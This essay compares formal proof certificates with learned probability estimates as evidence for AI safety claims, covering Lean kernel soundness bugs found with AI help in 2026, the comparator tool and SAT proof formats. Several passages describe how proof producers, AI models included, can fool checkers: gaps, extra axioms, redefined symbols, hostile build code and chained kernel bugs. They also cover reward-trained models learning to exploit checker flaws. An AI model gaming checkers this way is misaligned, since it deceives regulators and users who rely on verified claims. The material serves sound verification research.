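# Checking proof certificates and checking learned probability estimates

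## What is claimed, who checks it, and what a certificate is

A proof certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets a short program confirm the claim without repeating the search that led to it. A neural network trained to estimate probabilities also produces claims, for instance that an action has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm, but they come without comparable data. Anyone who has the network can run it again and get the same 2 per cent, but this doesn't confirm that the estimate is correct.

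This matters when the person who makes a claim and the person who relies on it are strangers. Suppose a company's AI system runs a chemical plant and proposes to open a relief valve on a tank. The company tells the regulator that the action is safe. The company is the *producer*, meaning the person, company or AI system that makes a claim and supplies the evidence for it. The regulator is the *outside party*, who must decide whether to accept the claim and has no reason to trust the producer. Computer scientists faced the same situation when machines began to run programs from unknown senders. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that the sender attach a proof that the program obeys a safety policy set in advance. The receiving machine can check the proof quickly, without cryptography and without consulting anyone else.

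Two designs for safe AI rely on these two kinds of evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system come with a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that it meets a formal description of acceptable effects (the *specification*) within a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes (the *world model*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops Scientist AI, a network trained to approximate the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign given the data. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, and the designs overlap because the 2024 framework also accepts estimates that converge with more computing power as a weaker form of guarantee. But a regulator can check a proof, and it is much less clear what a regulator can do with an estimate.

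### Finding factors and checking them

The claim that 8,051 is composite means that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The pair 83 and 97 is a *certificate* for this claim. The *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects certificates. Here it confirms that both numbers exceed 1 and that their product is 8,051, whereas someone without the pair has to search for it.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A small programming mistake can make it unsound. For example, if the programmer leaves out the test that both numbers exceed 1, the checker will accept 1 and 8,053 as evidence that 8,053 is composite, even though it is prime.

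For larger numbers, multiplying the factors takes a little longer, but finding them takes far longer. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to factor them. The 250-digit RSA-250 was factored in 2020 after about 2,700 core-years of computation (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the factors of a 270-digit number, which Stephen Weis found in September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Weis's page contains little more than the number and its two factors, which is all a reader needs to check the result. A reader can start the check by hand. The factors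 end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A checker that stopped there would be unsound, because many wrong pairs would pass. An ordinary computer does the whole multiplication in well under a second.

The check does not depend on how anyone found the factors. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and claimed that it divides RSA-260. His only explanation of the method was a remark about "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* called that account dubious but pointed out that anyone could confirm the result with a single division.

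Nobody has proved that finding answers is harder than checking them in general. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem with easily checked answers also has easily found ones, and it is still open as of December 2026. Certificates work either way, since multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm that they are factors of 8,051 even if someone discovered a fast way to factor.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) describe this arrangement in general terms in *Certifying Algorithms*. An ordinary program takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$, and the user can't tell whether a bug has made $y$ wrong. A certifying program also returns a witness, or certificate, $w$. The checker accepts the triple $(x, y, w)$ if and only if $w$ proves that $y$ is a correct output for $x$. They require the checker to be simple and the user to be able to understand why $w$ proves the claim. They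 knew of more than a hundred such algorithms, but no certificate was yet known for many problems, and they describe devising one as an art.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. For 8,051 it contains the few lines of the checker, the compiler and processor that run them, and the outside party's own copy of the number, since a dishonest producer could otherwise substitute an easier one. It excludes the producer's search program, hardware and honesty. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) looks back on a software library rebuilt along these lines from about 1995, and notes that an error goes unnoticed only if a module returns a wrong answer and the checker also misses the invalid certificate. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives a method for formally proving checkers correct, which is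 feasible because they are much shorter than the programs whose output they check.

### Showing that no bad case exists

The pair 83 and 97 is enough because the claim is that factors exist, and one example proves it. The claim "8,053 has no factors" is harder to prove. No single example can establish it, and a list of failed attempts does so only if the list is complete. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 8,053 is just under 90, so only the 24 primes below that need checking. Dividing 8,053 by each of them leaves a remainder every time, which proves the claim. The proof combines a theorem that establishes which cases suffice with a check of every one of them. For a number as long as RSA-896, the same list would contain more than $10^{132}$ primes. Far shorter certificates exist for large primes, but they rest on deeper theorems.

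A safety claim is usually a claim that no input makes a system cause harm. Testing cannot certify this, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has tried. One recorded failure, however, is a good certificate that the system can cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before users found ways around its precautions within a day of its public release.

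Sometimes a theorem guarantees that if one thing is absent, another is present. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Suppose a program must decide whether the points can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the colouring is the certificate. If they can't, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. Colours must alternate along the loop, so an odd loop would force its starting point to be both red and green. Every graph without a valid colouring contains an odd loop, so the program can always find one. The outside party doesn't need to know this, only to see that an odd loop rules out every valid colouring.

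When no such object is available, the certificate has to be a proof written out in steps. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other, so a relabelling that does this certifies that they are isomorphic. To show that they are not, the producer must rule out every relabelling. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) does this with a list of rule applications, and its checker reads and checks each one exactly once. Such proofs can be very long and still need only a small checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check formal proofs in general, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the AI system it concerns.

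### Two theories and one observation

Back at the plant, suppose nobody can prove that opening the valve is harmless, because nobody knows the valve's condition. The company can still offer a probability. A *theory* is one of the candidate world models that a Bayesian system considers. Here there are two theories, one that the valve is sound and one that it is sticky. The *prior* is the probability given to each theory before taking the data into account. Based on experience with similar valves, the company assigns 0.9 to sound and 0.1 to sticky.

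Then comes an observation. In a test, the valve opens late. A sound valve does this one time in ten, a sticky one six times in ten. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the probability of each theory after taking the data into account:

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

Here $T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over every theory under consideration.

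| Theory | Prior | Chance of late opening | Product | Posterior | Chance of a spill if the valve is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound valve | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Sticky valve | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The probability of harm is the average of the last column, weighted by the posterior: 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0806, or about 8 per cent. Before the test, the same calculation with the priors gave about 2 per cent, so one late opening roughly quadrupled the probability of harm.

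A producer might state a *harm bound*, a claimed upper limit on the probability of harm, of 10 per cent. That covers the average, but if the valve is sticky, the chance of a spill is 20 per cent, which exceeds the bound. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio addresses the harder problem of bounding the risk under the true theory when nobody knows which theory that is.

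With two theories, the regulator can recompute the whole table in a minute, so the posterior needs no certificate. Realistic systems consider so many theories that exact calculation is typically infeasible, because the sum in the denominator has a term for each one. This is why there is interest in *amortized inference*, which means training one network to answer many such questions instead of doing a fresh calculation for each. The network returns a number for the posterior, or directly for the risk, without a table that the regulator could recompute.

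### Three questions about a number

A regulator who receives the figure of 8 per cent can ask three separate things about it:

1. Did the producer run the calculation that it claims to have run?
2. Is the result correct for the stated model?
3. Does the model match the world?

Multiplying the factors of RSA-260 settles whether they are correct, so nobody needs to know what Lu really ran. Probabilities, unlike arithmetic, also have to match the outside world. Suppose the company's program has the two chances of a late opening the wrong way round, 0.6 for a sound valve and 0.1 for a sticky one. The products become 0.54 and 0.01, the posterior for a sticky valve drops to about 0.018, and the probability of harm comes out at 0.0046, about seventeen times too low. The company ran exactly the program it named and reported the output honestly, so the regulator would get 0.0046 again by rerunning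 the program and would not discover the error that way.

A trained network can be reproducibly wrong in the same way, but no line of its code contains swapped numbers for an inspector to find. Bengio and colleagues write $Q$ for the network's answer and $P_n$ for the exact posterior after $n$ pieces of data. Running the network again gives $Q$ again, but doesn't measure how far $Q$ is from $P_n$. Bengio had already listed this among the approach's open problems in 2024, asking how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors and how to ensure that the AI agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit them.

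Even an exact posterior can mislead, because it spreads probability only over the theories included in the model. Suppose the pipe behind the valve may be corroded, in which case the valve always opens late and using it always causes a spill. If this third theory has a prior of only 0.02, taken from the prior for a sound valve, the products become 0.088, 0.06 and 0.02, and the probability of harm rises from 8 to 19 per cent. The earlier figure was calculated correctly, but from a model that left out the corroded pipe.

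For this reason, Bengio and colleagues distinguish $P_n$ from $P^*$, the true process that generates the data, and they state that their theorems do not settle whether $P_n$ adequately recognises the relevant hazards. Proofs have the same limit, because the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues describe hold relative to a world model. A sound checker would rightly accept a proof that the risk is 8.06 per cent under the two-theory model, whatever the pipe's actual condition.

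## How a proof kernel re-checks a proof, and how kernels have failed

A company sending a regulator a formal proof has to write it in a language that a program can read, such as Lean. Lean is also a *proof assistant*, a system in which people or AI models state theorems, write proofs and have the computer check them. The *kernel* is the part that checks the proofs. If the kernel is sound, a bug elsewhere in Lean can waste a user's time but can't make the kernel accept a false statement. During 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false statements. In two of these cases, a separately written kernel also accepted the false proof.

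### From tactics to a proof term

A small theorem from the article *Lean (proof assistant)* shows what a kernel reads. It states that if $p$ and $q$ are both true, then $q$ and $p$ are both true:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The lines after `by` are *tactics*, commands that build a proof piece by piece. The first one assumes `p ∧ q` and names the assumption `h`. The next splits the goal `q ∧ p` into two smaller goals, and the last two lines prove these from the right and left halves of `h`. Lean turns the tactics into a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the whole proof:

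```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Lean treats each proposition as a type, much as other programming languages have types for numbers and text, and each proof as a value of that type. A proof of `p ∧ q` is a pair, made of a proof of `p` and a proof of `q`. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first statement into a proof of the second. The function above takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. To check it, the kernel works out the type of each piece:

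| Piece of the term | Type |
|---|---|
| `h` | `p ∧ q` (assumed) |
| `h.right` | `q` |
| `h.left` | `p` |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | `q ∧ p` |
| the whole function, for given `p` and `q` | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |

The kernel checks the term without searching for anything, and accepts it because the last line matches the theorem. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the function would return a proof of `p ∧ q` where the theorem requires `q ∧ p`, and the kernel would reject it.

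Checking that two types match can take some calculation. The usual proof of `1 + 1 = 2` is a term that proves `a = a` for any `a`, and the kernel has to evaluate `1 + 1` to check that the two sides agree. Some proofs require very long calculations, so Lean's kernel has fast arithmetic and a cache of earlier comparisons. It also has elaborate rules for user-defined data types. A few hundred lines may be enough to check formal proofs in general, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but Lean's kernel has thousands, and several of the 2026 bugs were in these additions.

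Tactics can be far more complicated than the kernel, because nobody has to trust them. A tactic called `grind` proves the theorem above in one step. Until August 2026 it had a bug that could make it treat two ways of writing the same number as different numbers. In one case this produced an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected, according to Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026.

### Sending the proof to someone else

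In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built Automath, an early system for writing proofs that a computer could check. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. Lean meets this criterion because its proof terms are certificates in the sense of the previous section.

Robin Milner and colleagues took a different approach in the 1970s with LCF. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only a few functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a value of that type. Tactics can call these functions in any order but have no other way to make a theorem. The system checks each step as it happens, so it doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards. The proof assistant Isabelle descends from LCF. For someone proving theorems on their own computer, the two designs give similar assurance. An outside party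 gets less from the LCF design because the producer can't send them a theorem held in the computer's memory. Unless the system also records its steps, the outside party has to rerun the producer's tactics in a copy of the whole prover.

With Lean, the producer can export the definitions and proof terms to a plain text file, which another program can check without running Lean. Chris Bailey wrote one such program, nanoda, in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean. Carneiro (2024) reported in *Lean4Lean* that it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. He also proved parts of the kernel correct in Lean.

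The export file for Mathlib has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The Arena is a public website that runs many kernels on the same files. It lists 33.7 minutes of processor time for the official kernel, 16.0 for nanoda and 40.3 for lean4lean. The fastest entry, nano-lean, needs 63 seconds. The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each program executes, so that figures from different computers are comparable. In a 2024 presentation, Lean developers attributed only about 4 per cent of the time spent building Mathlib to the official kernel. About 45 per cent went on typeclass inference, which includes working out what a symbol such as + means for the objects at hand.

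### When the producer may be cheating

Lean's developers recommend different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and in the reference manual they count unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones. This makes sense even if the AI model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. AI developers often train such models by rewarding them for each proof that the checker accepts, so if a model happens to exploit a flaw in the checker, training reinforces that behavior.

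The simplest way to cheat is to leave a gap in the proof, which Lean allows with the placeholder `sorry`. Users can also declare *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the theorems it cites. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms. If the list contains anything else, the proof depends on that assumption being true.

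The security company Trail of Bits wrote a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used this list to expose it. The theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean, while the one in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* fits in a screenshot. Lean's compiled code and its logic give different results for one operation on text, and the joke proof derives a contradiction from the difference. The kernel had no bug here. Lean's editor showed the tick marks that normally indicate a finished proof, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, which would have warned a reader who checked it that the proof trusted the compiler.

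Other tricks add nothing suspicious to the axiom list. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example. The first line redefines + on whole numbers to mean multiplication, and the second proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The kernel is right to accept the proof because the theorem now means that 1 times 0 is 0, but it still appears on screen as `1 + 0 = 0`. Shortly before Rute wrote this, a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek had found ordinary-looking proofs that made Lean skip the theorem without checking it. Proof producers can also attack the checking process directly. Lean files can contain programs that run when someone opens or builds the file, so a hostile file could alter the copy of Lean that is supposed to check it.

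The remedy is to keep the producer's code away from both the statement and the final check. Lean's developers now recommend a tool called *comparator*, which works as follows:

1. The outside party writes the theorem in a file of its own, without a proof, and lists the axioms it will allow.
2. Comparator builds the producer's files inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the proof terms.
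3. Outside the sandbox, comparator replays the exported proof through the kernel. It accepts only if the theorem matches the outside party's version and uses no other axioms.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem | Gaps in earlier theorems that it uses |
| List of axioms | Those gaps, and any extra assumptions | Code that adds theorems without checking them |
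| Replaying the stored proofs (lean4checker) | Theorems that the kernel never checked | Redefined symbols, specially corrupted files |
| Comparator | Redefined symbols, hostile code | Bugs in the kernel, comparator or sandbox, and mistakes in the outside party's own statement |

For the chemical plant, the regulator has to write the safety claim, which may still fail to express what the regulator meant. The producer can then use any method to find the proof. Mathematicians already use comparator in this way. For example, one AI-era formal proof about a problem of Paul Erdős on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comes with a separate project. That project states the theorem using only Mathlib and uses comparator to check the proof against that statement.

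Comparator can run nanoda alongside the official kernel, but this option is off in the sample configuration on Reservoir. Users who leave it off rely on the official kernel alone.

### False proofs that kernels accepted in 2026

Lean has a proposition called `False` that should have no proof. A proof of `False` could be used to prove any statement, so searching for one is a good way to test a kernel. In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such proofs in the kernels of Lean, the proof assistant Rocq and other systems.

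Lean's developers released two urgent fixes in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July. An attacker could exploit this bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, so it did not affect people who used comparator.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote a postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness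 bug #14576*. The official kernel had left one part of the definition unchecked for certain user-defined data types. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July, Comparator gave no protection when it ran only the official kernel.

Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean one, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. De Moura predicted that this would keep happening (Openwall security mailing list, 2026).

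The release of 10 August listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five also affected people who used comparator with the official kernel alone. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 listed a further batch. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a bug in how the kernel reused earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent built two different false proofs from it. Nanoda rejected both. Another bug made the kernel misclassify certain expressions, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers corrected the kernel's faulty test for these expressions, then found that an old copy of the test elsewhere in the kernel needed the same correction.

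Some of the August fixes concerned software that the kernel depends on. Older versions of the arithmetic library that Lean uses could give wrong answers in rare cases. On computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could also make a counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and so prove `False`. A kernel's trusted base therefore includes more than its own source code. An independent kernel helps if it doesn't share the same libraries, which is why nanoda was immune to the memory bug.

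Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written about the Collatz affair, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean.

### How independent the kernels are

The argument for a second kernel is that two programs written separately should rarely be wrong about the same proof. If each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept about one in a million. In his postmortem, de Moura defends a version of this argument. He wrote that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people who rely on this method have to keep both kernels up to date.

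That is a good argument about honest mistakes, since an accidental error in a long proof is unlikely to trigger bugs in both Lean and nanoda. But an attacker can study both programs, and needs only one usable bug in each and a proof that triggers both. The Collatz bug made such a proof easy to write even though the two bugs were independent. The official kernel never checked one part of the definition, so that part could contain anything, including an expression designed to trigger nanoda's bug. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't measure how hard such a proof is to find for an AI model that can try thousands of variations.

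The kernels also share some mistakes. Carneiro (2023) called lean4lean a "direct port of the C++ code" when he announced it, and it inherited the Collatz bug from the official kernel. Nanoda is a separate program, yet in August it accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean was unaffected this time, so neither program was reliably the safer second check.

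Results on the Lean Kernel Arena in late November 2026 give broader evidence of shared mistakes. The site had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Each attempted to check 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those, from four projects and in five programming languages, accepted the same one. Many of these programs are experiments that nobody would rely on, so the numbers don't measure the risk from the main kernels. But they show that people and AI models can make the same mistake in the same difficult place even when they rewrite a kernel in another language.

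On the other hand, a second kernel has caught real attacks. The Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves a false proof that exploited the August comparison bug. At least three releases of the official kernel, from version 4.28.0 to 4.33.0, accepted it. Exporting the proof and replaying it through the same kernel did not help, because the kernel had the same bug. Kernels that independently derived the relevant rules rejected the proof. I would tell a regulator that a second kernel makes an attack harder, though nobody has measured by how much, and that it helps most when its authors did not copy the first.

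### Repair and public re-checking

Defenders of Lean can point to how quickly its developers fix bugs. The Collatz fix took an hour. Trail of Bits reports that the disagreement used in the joke Fermat proof took five days to fix after it was reported, while a memory-safety problem in the same text operation took about three hours. OpenAI's models have also helped by finding bugs that the developers could then remove. The August release added a check that re-examines some of the rules the kernel generates for itself, as a precaution against similar bugs.

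A more lasting advantage of having the proof as a file is that anyone can recheck it after a kernel bug is fixed. The Arena does this in public. In its November results, 25 of the 36 entries accepted the whole of Mathlib, including nanoda, lean4lean and a version of the official kernel released after the August fixes. If one of Mathlib's theorems had depended on a bug that those fixes removed, the corrected kernel should have rejected it. The three main kernels also rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs as well, but this kind of error doesn't let a false theorem through.

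Anyone can contribute a new test, and the operators particularly want invalid proofs, so each published attack can become a test for every future kernel. But the collection covers only known attacks, so a perfect score doesn't rule out another bug like the ones from July and August, which were all in a kernel that people had used for years.

Re-checking also comes too late for some decisions. A journal can retract a theorem if a corrected kernel later rejects the proof, but if a regulator lets a company open a relief valve because of a false proof, the spill will have happened by the time anyone repairs the kernel. Before making such a decision, the regulator needs several up-to-date kernels to accept the proof, and has reason to ask how hard people have tried to make those kernels accept false proofs.

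### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Much AI-written mathematics reaches readers without any formal check. In the largest recent release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript.

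None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts included some. A kernel would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign at a step that mattered, so writing a complete formal proof would have exposed the error before publication.

The manuscripts with Lean code are probably more reliable, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for this because all three go back to one error. About 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among them. The absence of further withdrawals by 8 October does not mean that the remaining manuscripts are correct, because two days is far too short for mathematicians to read 722 papers.

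A result may also have Lean code that has not passed the checks described above. Xena recommends tests for AI-generated code before anyone relies on it, and noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A kernel can accept such a file in full without checking the paper's main result.

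## Proofs produced by SAT and SMT solvers

A *SAT solver* is a program that can automatically answer many questions about hardware, software and control systems, so engineers don't have to work out proofs by hand. It takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and decides whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. If one does, the formula is *satisfiable*.

To ask a solver about safety, engineers write down the rules that a system follows, add the statement that harm occurs, and ask whether all of this can be true at once. Suppose a tank at the chemical plant overheats unless two cooling pumps are both running. Let `a` mean that the first pump is running and `b` that the second one is. The first three lines below describe the controller, and the fourth describes the harm:

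1. `a or b`: at least one pump is running.
2. `a or not b`: the second pump never runs without the first.
3. `not a or b`: the first pump never runs without the second.
4. `not a or not b`: at least one pump is off, so the tank overheats.

Each line is a *clause*, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. If some values of `a` and `b` satisfied all four clauses, they would show how the tank can overheat, and anyone could check them by substitution. Those values would be the certificate for the answer "satisfiable". Here no such values exist, so the tank can't overheat under these rules. A regulator could confirm this by trying all four combinations, but with 100 variables there are more than $10^{30}$. The producer therefore has to supply a proof when a formula is unsatisfiable. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021)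 describes finding a compact format for such proofs as the real challenge.

### Deriving a contradiction

The proofs rely on *unit propagation*. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. This is enough to refute the four clauses in two steps:

- **Clause 5, `a`.** Assume the opposite, that `a` is false. Clause 1 then forces `b` to be true. But clause 2 needs `a` to be true or `b` to be false, so it fails. The assumption was wrong, and `a` must be true.
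- **Clause 6, the empty clause.** Clause 5 makes `a` true, and clause 3 then forces `b` to be true. Clause 4 now fails, and this time there was no assumption to blame. The solver records this as a clause with no alternatives, which can never hold.

Solvers find clauses like number 5 while searching. They try some values, reach a contradiction, and learn a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. The proof is essentially a log of the learned clauses.

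In the usual file format, called DIMACS, numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each list. With `a` as 1 and `b` as 2, the two steps look like this in the two main proof formats:

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add the clause `a` | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| Add the empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

A DRAT proof gives only the new clauses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, which also numbers each clause and gives *hints*, the earlier clauses that justify it. The first LRAT line adds clause 5, which contains only `a`, and cites clauses 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4 in the order the checker needs them.

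Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory. And both allow a type of step called RAT, which adds a clause that doesn't follow from earlier ones but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This is useful for arguments from symmetry. If a puzzle asks for numbers to go into two interchangeable boxes, the solver can assume the first number goes in the left box, since swapping the boxes turns any other solution into one where it does.

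### What hints save

To check `a` from the DRAT file, a checker has to search all the clauses for ones that propagate, which repeats much of the solver's work. With LRAT, it looks up clauses 1 and 2 instead. The hints can come from an untrusted source, because a wrong hint can only make a sound checker reject the proof.

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp tested this idea with a forerunner of LRAT in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016). They wrote a checker in 25 lines of Python and a faster one in C. The C checker took 14 minutes to check proofs for 280 competition problems, while drat-trim, the standard DRAT checker, took more than 30 hours. The 14 minutes don't include the time a modified version of drat-trim took to find the hints.

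Solvers can avoid that extra stage by writing the hints themselves. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, added this feature to the solver CaDiCaL, which made it about 5 per cent slower. On unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, producing and checking LRAT proofs added 30 per cent to the solving time, compared with 180 per cent for DRAT. Hints also make it easy to trace which clauses contributed to the final contradiction. Removing the other clauses often reduced the proof to a half or a third of its original size.

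Some LRAT checkers, called *verified checkers*, come with a formal proof that they are sound. Tan, Heule and Myreen developed one of these, cake_lpr, with a verified compiler, so their proof covers the machine code that runs (*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, 2023). According to a document on the website of the SAT Competition, an annual contest for solvers, the theorem is that if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula. The program may run out of memory and give no verdict. The theorem assumes that the processor and operating system behave as modelled, and it depends on the kernel of the proof assistant that checked it.

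Verified checkers no longer have to be slower than unverified ones. Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write a set of checkers and prove them correct. No human reviewed the code or proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the LRAT checker was as fast as the best unverified one on 65 large proofs, and about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the smaller proofs that both checked. Its guarantee is weaker than cake_lpr's because it depends on the ordinary Rust compiler. The most important part for a reviewer to read is the formal statement of what the checker guarantees, which is 26 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and takes a few minutes to read.

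### How large the proofs get

A famous early example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The problem is whether you can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The SAT formula has one variable per number, which is true if the number is in the first group. For each triple, one clause prevents all three numbers from being in the first group, and another prevents them all from being in the second. After simplification, 3,745 variables remained, with more than $10^{1127}$ combinations of values.

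The researchers split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 cores in about two days, using 35,000 hours of processor time. The proofs took up almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced this to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases instead. Checking the result from that file takes about 13,000 processor hours to regenerate the proofs and another 16,000 to check them. A reader also needs a separate proof that the million cases cover every possibility, since a missing case could contain a solution.

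Cruz-Filipe and colleagues then re-checked the whole proof with a verified checker. Adding hints increased the proof's size from 175 to 389 terabytes, and the work took 2,608 days of processor time.

Running the checker alongside the solver removes the need to store such files. *Happy Ending* (2024) proved that any 30 points with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. CaDiCaL sent each proof step directly to cake_lpr as it worked, with little loss of speed. As with LCF, this leaves no proof file to share, so an outside party who wants to check the result has to repeat the run, including the search.

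Improvements like these can't fully solve the problem of certificate size. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that certificates of unsatisfiability grow exponentially in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt. They also report that the largest certificates at recent competitions are starting to reach a terabyte.

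### The competition rules

The SAT Competition has required proofs in its unsatisfiable tracks since 2013, according to its page *Certified UNSAT*. In 2014, a few runs produced proofs of over 100 gigabytes, which exceeded the storage limit. For 2026, the competition's *Competition Tracks* limits solvers in the Main track to 5,000 seconds per problem and requires a certificate for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. Entrants choose a verified checker from a short list, and one wrong answer or certificate disqualifies the solver.

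In the 2025 SAT Competition, the time limit for checking a proof was 45,000 seconds, nine times the limit for solving, and a problem counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice checking took about as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. Memory caused more trouble than the time limit. Some runs crashed on large proofs after the contest moved from machines with 128 gigabytes of memory to machines with 30.

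Requiring proofs can also hold back new techniques, because a solver's developers have to work out how to justify each one. The competition has an Experimental track for solvers that can't yet produce these proofs, but a solver in that track wins an award only if it beats one of the top three solvers from the Main track.

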